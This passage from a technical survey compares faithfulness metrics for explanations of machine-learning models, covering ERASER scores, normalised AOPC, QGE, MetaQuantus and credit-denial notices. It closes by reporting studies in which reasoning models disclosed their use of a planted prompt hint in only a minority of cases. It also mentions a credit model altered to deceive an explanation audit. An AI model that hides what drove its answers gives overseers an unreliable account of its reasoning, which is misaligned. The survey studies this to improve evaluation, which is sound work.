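A degree of faithfulness also requires a definition of what is being measured. The loan model with a joint effect had two accurate lists of importance, and neither was more faithful than the other until someone defined "importance". Jacovi and Goldberg later moved in this direction in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2021), which describes how highlighted words can be faithful and still fail because people read a different causal story into them.

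Finally, people who act on explanations often need a yes or no. A lender either sends a notice or doesn't, so it needs a threshold for "sufficiently faithful". Treating faithfulness as a matter of degree postpones deciding whether an explanation is faithful enough until someone knows what it is for, but this is still better than rejecting every method because of one counterexample.

### Two reasonable scores, two winners

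DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, proposed two graded measures for explanations that select part of a text:

comprehensiveness = output for the whole input − output with the selected part removed

sufficiency = output for the whole input − output for the selected part alone

A higher comprehensiveness score is better because removing what the model relied on should lower its output. A lower sufficiency score is better because the selected part alone should keep the output high.

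The two scores can rank explanations in opposite orders, even for a very simple model. Suppose a model outputs 0.6 if feature a or feature b is present, and adds 0.4 if feature c is present. All three are present, so the output is 1. One explanation selects a, and another selects c:

| Selected feature | Output with only this feature | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Output without this feature | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
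|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0 |
| c | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The explanation that selects a scores higher on sufficiency, and the one that selects c scores higher on comprehensiveness. Both scores are correct. On its own, a supports more of the output than c does, but the model can produce the output without a because b has the same effect.

DeYoung and colleagues found the same conflict in real text models. They used seven collections of text and three explanation methods: the gradient, LIME and attention, which is the weight a network gives to each word when it combines them. These methods score every word, so they selected the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and averaged the results. The gradient had better comprehensiveness than attention on all seven collections, but worse sufficiency on five of them. For film reviews, the gradient scored 0.142 on comprehensiveness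 and attention scored 0.129. On sufficiency, where lower is better, the gradient scored 0.112 and attention scored 0.097.

LIME had the best result on both scores for six of the seven collections, so they don't always conflict. When they do, someone has to decide which matters more, and DeYoung and colleagues deliberately gave neither priority.

Evaluators must also decide how to combine the two scores. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025), which concerns networks that analyse graphs, defines the degree of faithfulness as the harmonic mean of sufficiency and necessity, both scaled so that higher is better. Necessity is high when disturbing the selected part changes the prediction. Suppose one explanation scores 0.9 and 0.2, and another scores 0.5 on both. The second ranks higher by harmonic mean (0.5 against 0.33), but the first ranks higher by ordinary average (0.55 against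 0.5). The harmonic mean suits someone who needs both properties, but someone who needs only one has no reason to use it.

### Three choices inside every score

The three choices in Shanklin and colleagues' breakdown of scores show where such reversals come from:

| Score | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | The selected part removed | The output falls | None, for a single selection |
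| Sufficiency | Everything else removed | The output stays high | None, for a single selection |
| AOPC | More and more of the top-ranked features replaced | The output falls | Average |
| Faithfulness correlation | Random sets of features replaced | The output falls in line with the attributions | Correlation |
| Infidelity | Any disturbances the evaluator chooses | The fall matches the predicted fall | Average squared error |

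Comprehensiveness and AOPC have the same favourable response and differ only in their altered inputs. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency differ in both.

To prove that these choices matter, Shanklin and colleagues constructed a model with four features and an output of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. They compared three attributions of this output, using the top two features of each for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

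| Attribution | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (12, 3, 2, 1) | 0 | 19 | 14 |
| (2, 4, 3, 1) | 25.5 | 13 | 15 |
| (2, 1, 4, 3) | 28 | 14 | 19 |

Each attribution ranks first on one score. The first perfectly predicts the effect of removing each feature, but its top two features alone produce an output of only 1. The model is fairly ordinary, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

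Shanklin and colleagues consider three reasons why scores might disagree. Researchers might have different ideas of what faithfulness is, make the same idea precise in different ways, or measure the same quantity with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the disagreement mostly comes from making the same idea precise in different ways. If they are right, an evaluator has to ask which version suits the explanation's use. If the scores were instead imperfect measurements of one quantity, checking them against each other would help to find the errors.

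Their argument is convincing for the eight scores they analysed, which all measure faithfulness using the model's outputs. None of these scores would satisfy someone who thinks a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal calculation.

#### Choosing the reasons for a credit denial

Shanklin and colleagues tested their approach on the notices that US lenders send to rejected applicants. The official interpretation of the rules doesn't require lenders to use any particular method to choose the reasons they give, but it describes two as examples. Both pick the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below an average. One uses the average of applicants whose total scores were at or slightly above the required score, and the other uses the average of all applicants.

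The procedure from Wells Fargo's researchers groups related columns into factors, such as credit history, and uses Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's risk score and that of an approved reference profile among those factors. The notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues proved that this procedure ranks notices of equal length in the same order as a version of faithfulness correlation. They could then ask whether the purpose of a notice justifies each choice within that score.

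They found good reasons for choosing the reference profile. A notice has to explain why the lender denied the application instead of approving it, and it should show applicants where they fell short. Both aims, and the regulator's example of applicants who only just passed, favour a profile close to the approval threshold. The Wells Fargo procedure allows such a profile, but its researchers illustrated it with a stronger one, with every column set at a favourable 75th percentile.

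The choice can change the notice. Suppose a risk score adds 2 points for each late payment and 0.1 points for each percent of available credit in use:

| | Late payments | Credit in use |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected applicant | 2 | 60% |
| Average of applicants who only just passed | 0.5 | 50% |
| Strong profile | 0 | 10% |
| Extra points compared with those who only just passed | 3 | 1 |
| Extra points compared with the strong profile | 4 | 5 |

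A notice with one reason would name late payments if the lender used the first comparison, and credit use if it used the second.

The purpose of the notice doesn't determine how to treat joint effects. Shapley values avoid counting them twice, but a notice lists reasons without amounts, so the rules don't require the reasons to be the largest shares of a total. Helping applicants correct errors is a reason to rank factors by the effect of correcting each one alone, but that measure leaves out penalties that either of two bad factors can trigger on its own.

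Shanklin and colleagues leave this question open, along with the choices of favourable response and combination, so their analysis narrows the range of suitable scores but doesn't settle on one. It does identify a specific question for a regulator, which is how a notice should rank factors that matter only in combination.

### A score without a scale

A score can be hard to interpret on its own. In *Normalized AOPC*, Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024) give the example of an AOPC of 0.25, which is high if the best possible order of removal would score 0.3, but not if it would score 0.8. They found that the best possible scores of two models on the same data averaged about 0.3 and 0.8.

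Correct attributions can get different scores. Edin and colleagues give the example of two linear models with four features, all equal to 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model, and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second. Both models output 1, and each feature's contribution is its weight. If an evaluator removes the features one by one, starting with the largest contribution, the first model's output has fallen by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and 1 after each removal, an average of 0.75. The second model's output has fallen by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, an average of 0.9. The second model's explanation gets a better score because that model relies on fewer features.

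Interactions between features can have a larger effect. Edin and colleagues describe one model that needs either feature from each of two pairs, and another that needs both features from each pair. The best possible order of features scores 0.6 for the first model, and the worst possible order scores 0.65 for the second. Comparing these scores would therefore favour the worst explanation of the second model over the best explanation of the first. They found eleven studies in leading machine-learning venues that compared AOPC between models.

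They propose rescaling each score by the limits for that model and input:

normalised AOPC = (AOPC − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

This can't change the order of two explanations of the same output, but it can change which method has the better average. Suppose the possible scores range from 0 to 0.2 for one input and from 0 to 0.8 for another:

| Method | First input | Second input | Average | Average after rescaling |
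|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.300 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.325 | 0.50 |

B has the better ordinary average because scores on the second input span a wider range, so that input counts for more. Rescaling gives the inputs equal weight. This seems fairer, but an input on which every order scores nearly the same then counts as much as one on which the order matters a lot.

Finding the exact limits means trying every order, and a text of 12 words has about 479 million possible orders. For longer texts, Edin and colleagues use a search that builds orders step by step and keeps only the most promising ones. In their tests on twelve language models, rescaling could substantially change which models appeared to have the most faithful explanations.

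A normalised score of 1 means that no other order would have scored better with the same replacement values, but the explanation may still be unfaithful. The highest-scoring order may be one that produces especially confusing inputs, and a faithful explanation would then score below 1 because it confuses the model more slowly.

### Comparing with random and reversed explanations

An easier way to interpret a score is to compare it with the score of an explanation that should be bad. For a few measures, such as the Focus score, the design determines the chance level. AOPC and comprehensiveness have no fixed chance level, so evaluators usually measure it by scoring random explanations.

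DeYoung and colleagues did this by giving words random importance and averaging over ten runs. On FEVER, a collection of factual claims to verify, attention had a comprehensiveness of 0.037, compared with 0.034 for random importance, and their sufficiency was the same. On MultiRC, a reading test, the gradient had a comprehensiveness of 0.077, compared with 0.029 for random importance. But on e-SNLI, which tests whether one sentence follows from another, random importance scored 0.081. A reader who saw only the 0.077 and the 0.081 would probably think random importance was the better explanation.

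One random explanation may do unusually well or badly, and testing many takes time. Eiras-Franco, Hedström and Höhne (2025), in *Evaluate with the Inverse*, use the reversed explanation instead. Their Quality Gap Estimate (QGE) has three steps:

1. Score the explanation as usual.
2. Rearrange its values so that the most important feature becomes the least important, the second most important becomes the second least important, and so on. For example, (0.1, −0.1, 9, 4) becomes (4, 9, −0.1, 0.1).
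3. Score the reversed explanation and subtract the result from the first score.

If higher scores are better, a QGE well above zero suggests that the explanation is better than most alternatives. A QGE near zero suggests that its order is about as good as any other.

Eiras-Franco and colleagues wanted QGE to preserve the original score's ranking of explanations. They checked this on Avila, a table with ten columns, by scoring all 3,628,800 orders of the columns for each of five inputs. QGE kept 85% of pairs of explanations in the same order as pixel flipping. Comparison with random explanations needed more than six of them to do as well, while QGE needs only one extra calculation. QGE also did better than comparison with a single random explanation on every larger collection of images and text they tried. It brought almost no benefit for faithfulness correlation, which they attribute to that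 score varying between runs.

However, random explanations disturb the ranking only if each explanation gets its own random draw. An evaluator who subtracts the same random explanation's score from every explanation of an input leaves their order unchanged. QGE can't avoid the problem in this way, because every explanation has its own reverse. The model that outputs 0.6 for a or b, plus 0.4 for c, shows the effect. The scores below are average falls in the output as an evaluator removes all three features one by one:

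| Order of removal | Score | Score in reverse order | QGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| c, a, b | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.07 |
| a, b, c | 0.53 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| a, c, b | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |

The second order has a better score than the third but a worse QGE, because its reverse is one of the best orders. Its score equals the average for all six possible orders, yet its negative QGE makes it look below average.

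QGE doesn't put different models on a common scale either. The correct attributions for Edin and colleagues' two linear models have QGEs of 0.75 − 0.50 = 0.25 and 0.90 − 0.35 = 0.55, so the sign of QGE is easier to interpret than its size. QGE is most useful as a quick warning, since a value near zero suggests that the explanation's ranking made little difference to the score.

### Raising a score without improving the explanation

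A comparison with random explanations can't protect a score from someone who designs a model to do well on it. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, greatly increased comprehensiveness without changing a model's predictions or explanations for ordinary texts. (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it.)

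They added a detector that recognises whether a text is complete, has had its explanation removed, or consists only of the explanation. Complete texts go to the original model. If the explanation is missing, the program sets the confidence in the predicted label to 0, and if only the explanation is present, it sets the confidence to 1. The results for film reviews were:

| Explanation | Comprehensiveness, original model | Comprehensiveness, with the detector |
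|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.18 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.26 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Random words | 0.01 | 0.65 |

With the detector, random words scored higher than any of the real methods did without it.

Adding the detector creates a new model, which does lose confidence when the selected words are missing. But people use the model on complete reviews, where its behaviour hasn't changed, so the higher score can't mean that the explanations have become more faithful to what the model does there. A developer who trained a model to achieve high comprehensiveness might also produce this loss of confidence by accident.

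Hsia and colleagues also tested EVAL-X, a set of scores meant to catch explanations that only encode the prediction. For example, an explanation method could highlight a full stop in every positive review and a comma in every negative one. EVAL-X uses a separate model, trained on texts with randomly hidden words, to predict the label from the highlighted words alone. Hsia and colleagues found two simple ways of encoding the prediction that still got the best possible scores.

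#### Choosing the settings that make a method win

An evaluator can also change the result without changing the model. Wickstrøm and colleagues, who had moved LRP from last place to first by switching to blurring, searched systematically for such changes. They considered 18 combinations of settings, all based on common choices in published research: three sizes of removed piece, three replacements (two kinds of random noise and blurring), and whether to put the attributions on a common scale first.

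They looked for the combination that gave one chosen method the greatest advantage over the other two. On PneumoniaMNIST, a collection of small chest X-rays, they could make any of the three methods win. Lower scores are better:

| Method | Ordinary settings | Settings chosen for LRP | Settings chosen for the gradient | Settings chosen for Kernel SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 21.31 | 43.53 | 25.86 | 26.42 |
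| Size of the gradient | 23.28 | 47.42 | 19.61 | 19.95 |
| Kernel SHAP | 22.06 | 45.30 | 19.99 | 19.55 |

A researcher who published any one of these columns could cite earlier work that used each of its settings. On ImageNet, however, the gradient won whichever method the settings were chosen to favour, although the choice of settings could reduce its lead over Kernel SHAP from 3.79 to 0.45.

Wickstrøm and colleagues address this with the Mean Resilience Rank. They rank the methods under every combination of settings and average the ranks, so one convenient combination can't decide the outcome. With three methods, a method that always came first would score 0, one that always came last would score 0.67, and equally good methods would average 0.33. Across four image collections, LRP scored 0.29, Kernel SHAP 0.31 and the gradient 0.41. The first two scores are close to each other and to 0.33,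 and the ranks varied a lot between settings, so these results give little reason to prefer LRP to Kernel SHAP.

That is useful, because any single combination would have produced a more definite winner. But the remedy has weaknesses, several of which Wickstrøm and colleagues acknowledge. It requires many more calculations, and someone still has to choose the settings. Adding several kinds of blurring, for example, would favor methods that handle blurring well.

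A method's average rank also depends on which other methods are in the comparison. Suppose A beats B under two combinations of settings and loses to B under a third, so A has the better average rank. The evaluator then adds two methods that rank below both A and B under the first two combinations, and below B but above A under the third. If first place counts as 0, A's ranks are now 0, 0 and 3, and B's are 1, 1 and 0. B now has the better average, although nothing about A or B has changed.

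Tětková, Dreier and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation*, compared explanation methods for networks that detect a fungal infection and missing skin in images of barley grains. They measured the robustness and quality of the explanations, as well as their agreement with areas marked by a human annotator. No ranking held for all these measures, so they combined the different kinds of score, across different settings, into one ranking for these data. A method can therefore gain places by highlighting what the annotator would highlight, whether or not the network relied on it. Such a ranking may suit a company that wants explanations its staff will accept, but it doesn't rank the methods by faithfulness.

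Averaging ranks makes most sense when the settings measure the same thing in different ways, such as with several sets of random replacement values. It makes less sense when the settings correspond to different questions, such as replacing a loan applicant's income with zero or with the average income, because averaging the two doesn't help an applicant who needs the answer to only one.

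## Testing the evaluation methods themselves

Averaging over many settings can make a ranking of explanation methods more stable, but it can't show that the underlying scores measure faithfulness. Testing that directly would require explanations already known to be faithful or unfaithful, so it faces the same Challenge of Unverifiability.

Reliability is easier to test, because an evaluator only has to repeat a measurement and compare the results. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics* (Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues, 2019) points out that a valid score must be reliable, but a reliable score may not be valid. For example, scoring each explanation by the number of letters in the method's name would give GradCAM 7 and LIME 4 for every image and every network. These scores would be perfectly consistent but unrelated to faithfulness. Reliability tests can therefore rule scores out, but passing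 one is only weak evidence that a score is valid.

### Do different images give the same ranking?

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their methods from psychology, where researchers have long had to check whether questionnaires and aptitude tests give consistent results. In their analogy, the network is the person taking the tests, the explanation methods are the tests, each image is an examiner, and the faithfulness score is the marking scheme. If the score is reliable, it should rank the explanation methods in much the same order from one image to the next.

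They trained a small network on CIFAR-10 and explained its outputs for 10,000 test images. They used the size of the gradient, gradient times input, a version of SHAP, and deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP. They also included an edge detector. One of their scores was AOPC, which replaces more and more of the highest-ranked pixels. The other was Faithfulness Estimate, the correlation between each pixel's attribution and the fall in the output when that pixel alone is replaced. They measured agreement between images with Krippendorff's alpha:

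alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

Alpha is 1 if every image gives the same ranking and 0 if the rankings agree no more than they would by chance. Researchers often treat rankings with an alpha below 0.65 as unreliable.

| Score | Replacement value | Alpha with the edge detector | Alpha without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AOPC, 100 pixels | Average colour | 0.48 | 0.37 |
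| AOPC, 100 pixels | Random colours | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | Average colour | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| Faithfulness Estimate | Random colours | 0.10 | 0.09 |

The highest agreement in the whole experiment was 0.48, partly because the edge detector ranked near the bottom for most images. Among the four real methods, agreement was only 0.37.

With so many images, the average scores were very precise. But someone explaining one new image can't use the average ranking to predict which method will score best on it. This is true whether the rankings differ between images because the score is erratic or because SHAP is more faithful for some images and the gradient for others.

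Tomsett and colleagues also checked whether different faithfulness scores agree. For each explanation method, they measured the correlation between AOPC and Faithfulness Estimate across images, which ranged from 0.00 for SHAP to 0.34 for the size of the gradient. Even two versions of AOPC that differed only in the replacement colour had correlations of just 0.57 to 0.77.

Their remaining test is harder to interpret. They checked whether the scores of different explanation methods rise and fall together from image to image, and treated a high correlation as a good sign. Average correlations ranged from 0.13 to 0.67, and AOPC had the highest. But if a network loses confidence in an image after almost any damage, every method gets a high AOPC for that image. A high correlation may therefore show that the score depends more on the image than on the explanation.

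They left out psychology's most familiar check, giving the same test twice, because their network and explanation methods always produce the same result. However, random replacement colours can differ between runs, so repeating the measurements that use them would still have been informative.

Tomsett and colleagues used one network and present their results as an illustration that scores can be unreliable, not as proof that they always are. They recommend that evaluators run the same checks on their own model and data. In 2024, Fresz and colleagues ran a similar test of scores for image explanations, treating the images as examiners.

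### Explanations that should come last

Another simple check is to include an explanation that ignores the network and see whether it ranks last. Tomsett and colleagues used an edge detector. It scored badly when they replaced the most important pixels first, but it was among the best when they replaced the least important first, where a slower fall in confidence is better. They suggest this is because an edge detector gives low importance to large areas of one colour, and replacing those areas with the average colour removes little information.

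*An Experimental Investigation into the Evaluation of Explainability Methods* (Stassin, Englebert and colleagues, 2023) made this check more systematic by ranking nine real methods and three dummy explanations using 14 scores, six of them for faithfulness. The dummies were an edge filter, a fixed blob in the centre of the image, and random values. The study used 2,000 ImageNet photographs with ResNet-50 and VGG-16, and 2,000 CIFAR-10 images with another ResNet-50.

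No faithfulness score consistently ranked all three dummy explanations badly. Pixel flipping and Selectivity, which replaces patches instead of single pixels, ranked the random values well on ResNet-50. Another score, which measures how steadily confidence rises as an evaluator adds features in order of importance, ranked the blob best on one data set and worst on the other. On VGG-16, all the methods had similar average ranks, so the scores hardly separated real explanations from dummies.

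The blob sometimes deserves a good rank. Photographs often have their main object in the centre, so a fixed blob can cover the pixels a network relied on. An edge filter can also happen to highlight those pixels. Neither method is trustworthy, because its output wouldn't change if the network did, but a score computed from one output at a time can't detect that.

This doesn't account for the good ranks of random values, which probably have more to do with how scattered pixels affect the network. Stassin and colleagues observed that gradient methods, which also produce scattered maps, usually beat other methods on faithfulness scores. Replacing pixels all over an image may lower the network's confidence quickly because the result looks so unlike a photograph.

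They also recomputed the faithfulness scores with black, white and two kinds of random replacement values. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings put every pair of methods in the same order. For pixel flipping, tau sometimes fell below 0.2, which means that two rankings agreed on fewer than 60% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Selectivity was the exception, with tau always above 0.85. This consistency does not show that Selectivity is correct, because it was also one of the scores that ranked random values well.

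In 2025, Rawal and colleagues found the same problem in tabular data. They compared six real explanation methods and a random explainer on four data sets about credit, income and criminal justice, using logistic regression and neural networks. The random explainer ranked particularly well on PGI and PGU, which disturb the most and least important features. This is likely because small disturbances often leave the prediction unchanged, whichever features they affect.

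Rawal and colleagues converted each score to a common scale, which shows the order of the methods but not the size of the original differences, so the random explainer may have been only slightly ahead. Even a small lead would be a problem for anyone who uses PGI or PGU to choose a method, because a score that barely distinguishes real explanations from random ones can't be trusted to distinguish between two real ones.

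### MetaQuantus

MetaQuantus, the tool that Hedström and colleagues built for testing evaluation methods, adds noise to the input or the network and measures how the evaluation method's score changes. The score should change when the noise changes the network's prediction and stay the same when it doesn't.

The example settings for images are:

| Where the noise goes | Small noise, same prediction | Large noise, different prediction |
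|---|---|---|
| Input | Add a random number between −0.001 and 0.001 to each pixel | Add a random number between 0 and 1 to each pixel |
| Weights | Multiply each weight by a random number with mean 1 and spread 0.001 | Multiply each weight by a random number with mean 1 and spread 2 |

The multipliers come from a normal distribution. After adding the noise, the evaluator explains the network's output again, recalculates the score, and repeats this several times. Two criteria measure how the noise affected the scores.

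**Intra-consistency** compares the scores of one explanation method before and after the noise is added. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test gives a p-value, and a high p-value means that the two sets of scores could easily come from the same distribution. The result is the average p-value for small noise and 1 minus the average p-value for large noise, because large noise should change the scores.

**Inter-consistency** uses several explanation methods. When the noise is small, it is the proportion of methods that keep their rank. Suppose three methods score 0.76, 0.86 and 0.66, and so rank 2, 1 and 3. If noise changes the scores to 0.80, 0.79 and 0.66, only the third method keeps its rank, so the inter-consistency for that image is 1/3. When the noise is large, inter-consistency is the proportion of scores that get worse.

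The overall result is the average of the four numbers. For pixel flipping on ImageNet, with noise in the weights, it is:

(0.515 + 1.000 + 0.719 + 0.863) / 4 = 0.774

The numbers are, in order, intra-consistency for small and large noise, then inter-consistency for small and large noise. Pixel flipping averaged 0.623 with noise in the input, which brings its overall average to 0.698.

Hedström and colleagues tested ten evaluation methods this way. On ImageNet, they used a ResNet-18, 206 images and three explanation methods. No evaluation method scored close to 1. Pixel flipping had the highest overall average and faithfulness correlation the lowest, at 0.480. The weight randomisation test, which they turned into a score by averaging the correlations between heatmaps, had 0.697. The gap between pixel flipping and the randomisation test is far smaller than the variation between repeated runs.

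#### What an average of 0.48 means

For comparison, Hedström and colleagues tested an obviously useless score that always gives the same values. It gets full marks for both small-noise parts and zero for both large-noise parts, so its average is 0.5, which is higher than faithfulness correlation's 0.480.

Random numbers are another useful comparison. If a score draws new random numbers each time, its p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and average 0.5. Each of three methods keeps its rank a third of the time, and half of the scores get worse. The table compares these expected values with the ImageNet results for noise in the weights:

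| Score | Intra-consistency, small noise | Intra-consistency, large noise | Ranks kept after small noise | Scores worse after large noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel flipping | 0.515 | 1.000 | 0.719 | 0.863 | 0.774 |
| Faithfulness correlation | 0.497 | 0.586 | 0.329 | 0.546 | 0.490 |
| Random numbers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.46 |
| The same values every time | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

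After noise too small to change any prediction, explanation methods kept their ranks under faithfulness correlation no more often than they would by chance. Hedström and colleagues used random replacement values for both faithfulness scores, and faithfulness correlation also picks random sets of pixels, so much of the instability may come from the score's own random choices. Whatever the cause, someone choosing an explanation method could find that a second run ranks a different method first.

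Faithfulness correlation did somewhat better on MNIST, where large noise clearly changed its scores. But its rankings were still unstable. It preserved 19% of ranks, compared with the 17% expected by chance with six explanation methods. Pixel flipping preserved about 30%.

A good evaluation method whose scores vary slightly and harmlessly between runs gets about 0.5 on the p-value for small noise, so its average is only about 0.875 even if it is perfect on the other three parts. No method that uses random replacement values should therefore be expected to average near 1.

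The p-value also does not measure whether a change is large enough to matter. If small noise raises the scores of ten images by tiny, slightly different amounts, the p-value is about 0.002 because all the changes are in the same direction. This may explain the results for a score called Complexity, which measures how spread out a heatmap is. Complexity kept every rank on ImageNet after small noise in the input but got only 0.170 for intra-consistency.

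### A consistent score can still be wrong

MetaQuantus catches a score that never changes, such as the number of letters in a method's name. But a slightly more elaborate useless score, one that also ignores the explanation, would do very well. This score is the network's confidence in its original label, rounded to one decimal place, plus a thousandth for each letter in the explanation method's name. Small noise rarely affects the rounded confidence, so the scores and ranks stay the same. Large noise changes the label, so confidence in the original label usually falls. All four parts of the MetaQuantus result would therefore be close to 1.

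In the real results, pixel flipping and the weight randomisation test had the two highest averages on ImageNet, but both had given random values a good rank in some of Stassin and colleagues' experiments. Hedström and colleagues themselves caution that reliability doesn't imply validity.

#### Should the score fall when the network is scrambled?

The large-noise requirement has a more basic problem. After an evaluator scrambles the weights, the explanation method explains the scrambled network, and the new explanation may be as faithful to it as the original explanation was to the original network. If so, a valid score should stay the same.

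For example, the gradient of a linear model always has an infidelity of zero, so its score stays at zero after an evaluator scrambles the weights. This score is correct, but MetaQuantus would count the unchanged score as a failure in both large-noise parts.

Hedström and colleagues defend the requirement in an appendix by describing an ideal score that recovers each explanation method's true quality. They assume that this quality varies only slightly and that the score on the undisturbed network is already close to its upper limit, so any change after large noise can only make the score worse. They acknowledge that real scores vary more than this, so the assumption may fail, and they don't expect this part of the result to reach 1.

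This explains why any change should be a decrease, but not why there should be a change at all. If a method's true quality varies only slightly, its explanations of the scrambled network should be nearly as good as before. Some explanation methods are designed for trained networks and might work less well on a scrambled one, which would be a reason to expect a decrease. But an evaluator would have to show this for each method, and would need a valid score to do so.

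The small-noise requirement is more reasonable, but it also has an exception. A tiny change to the weights can noticeably alter a gradient heatmap without changing the prediction. If the new heatmap is less faithful, a valid score should change too, so the instability may come from the explanation rather than the scoring method.

For these reasons, the four separate numbers are more useful than their average. The proportion of ranks that stay the same after small noise is added is the easiest to interpret, because its chance level is known and it indicates whether the same method would have won if the evaluator had run the comparison again.

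### Models with known mechanisms

To test validity, researchers need a model whose workings they know. In *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI*, Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover (2024) used decision trees, which reach an output through a series of tests on single features. They trained the trees on two sets of pictures of circles, squares and crosses, one with black backgrounds and the other with textured backgrounds. They then used four metrics to score what they considered perfect explanations: AOPC, faithfulness correlation, Faithfulness Estimate and infidelity. None of the metrics gave the perfect score they expected, and the closest was 30% away. They concluded that the metrics aren't reliable enough for real use.

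But their perfect explanation is itself a choice. It gives importance to every pixel that the tree asked about on the way to its output, weighted by a measure of how well each question separated the training examples. A feature can be on that path without affecting the output. Suppose a tree for loans first asks about income and then about late payments:

| | No late payments | Late payments |
|---|---|---|
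| High income | 1 | 0.5 |
| Low income | 1 | 0 |

For an applicant with a high income and no late payments, the tree tests both features, so both are on the path. But changing the income alone leaves the output at 1. A score that removes one feature at a time would correctly count against an explanation that gives income a large importance. Some of the 30% may therefore come from different definitions of importance rather than errors in the scores.

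#### Comparing a true explanation with a false one

A less demanding test checks only whether a score is higher for the faithful explanation in a pair than for the unfaithful one, so researchers don't have to decide what value a perfect explanation should get. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) uses the term diagnosticity for the proportion of pairs ranked correctly. Chan and others introduced this measure in 2022. A score that ranked pairs at random would have a diagnosticity of about 50%.

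Rawal and colleagues' fairwashing test is a good recent example for attributions, in which PGI preferred the true explanations in seven of the ten cases, PGU in three and AXE in all ten. Guessing would get at least seven out of ten right about 17% of the time, so PGI's result isn't clearly better than guessing. Guessing would get all ten right only about 0.1% of the time. (These figures treat the ten cases as independent, which is generous because they come from only three data sets.)

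In one of PGI's failures, on a credit model altered to deceive LIME, the false explanations scored higher on average than the true ones (0.148 versus 0.032). However, the false explanations named the feature that the altered model uses for artificial inputs like those PGI creates. PGI was therefore measuring how the model behaves on such inputs, not how it treats real applicants. The test is strong evidence against using PGI or PGU to audit a lender who may be trying to hide discrimination, but weaker evidence about how the two metrics perform on ordinary models.

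#### Networks written by hand

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) supports a wider range of tests. Lee and colleagues set the weights of small neural networks by hand so that each network has a single known behaviour, and paired each network with artificial data. The networks aren't trained, so they can't learn a different rule from the intended one. Lee and colleagues used them to test explanation methods and found a discrepancy in how a popular software library implements one method. An evaluator could also use the networks to test an evaluation score, by checking whether it ranks the expected attribution above a wrong one.

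The clearest cases involve features that can't affect the prediction. One of the networks adds some features equally to the scores of all classes, then converts the scores to probabilities. If two classes have scores of 2 and 1, the first gets a probability of 73%. Adding 5 to both gives scores of 7 and 6 and the same probability. If an evaluation ranks an explanation of the probability higher because it names one of these features, the evaluation is wrong. The evaluator still has to specify whether the explanation is of the probability or the scores, because these features do affect the scores.

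Other behaviours have no single correct attribution. Lee and colleagues describe a medical model in which a normal temperature lowers the predicted risk, unless the patient has just taken a drug that reduces fever. Suppose the temperature would lower the risk by 3 points and the drug cancels this completely. One explanation gives the temperature −3 and the drug +3. Another gives the temperature 0, because removing only the temperature reading changes nothing, and the drug +3, because removing only the drug lowers the risk by 3. Both accurately describe a model that we understand completely. Lee and colleagues provide expected attributions for some logical rules, such as "A and B", but not for logical formulas in general, where they evaluate explanations with infidelity instead.

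It is also uncertain whether a score that works on a small model will work on a large one. In early experiments, Tomsett and colleagues made their own correct heatmaps, using images generated by rules from tests of human visual reasoning. They could do this only for very simple models, and the results didn't indicate how the scores would behave on more complex ones.

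## The same tests applied to language models

Language models are far larger than hand-written networks, and they can describe their own reasoning in ordinary sentences. A model may write an explanation after it answers, or write out its reasoning first, in a text called a chain of thought. There is no correct description to compare either text with, so evaluators use the same kinds of noise as they do for attributions:

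| Noise | Assumed response |
|---|---|
| Add a hint or a word to the prompt | If the answer changes, a faithful explanation mentions the addition |
| Cut the reasoning text short or put a mistake in it | The answer changes if the model used the text |
| Make the model forget what one reasoning step states | The answer changes if the model relied on that knowledge |
| Randomise all the weights | Scores for explanations of the model's internal activity get worse |

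### Hints in the prompt

In a hint test, an evaluator asks a multiple-choice question twice. The second time, the prompt includes a hint that points to a different answer, such as a line saying that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. If the model switches to B, the hint caused the switch, provided the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The evaluator scores only the questions on which the model switches to B. The reasoning text passes if it mentions the hint and fails if it doesn't.

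Turpin and others introduced this kind of test in 2023, and researchers have since applied it to reasoning models, which write long chains of thought before they answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Chen and others tried six kinds of hint on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026), Chen and others found that reasoning models revealed their use of a hint in only 1% to 20% of cases. The same paper reports that Young (2026) found faithfulness rates from 39.7% to 89.9% in twelve open-weight models, and that the training method predicted the rate better than the model's size did.

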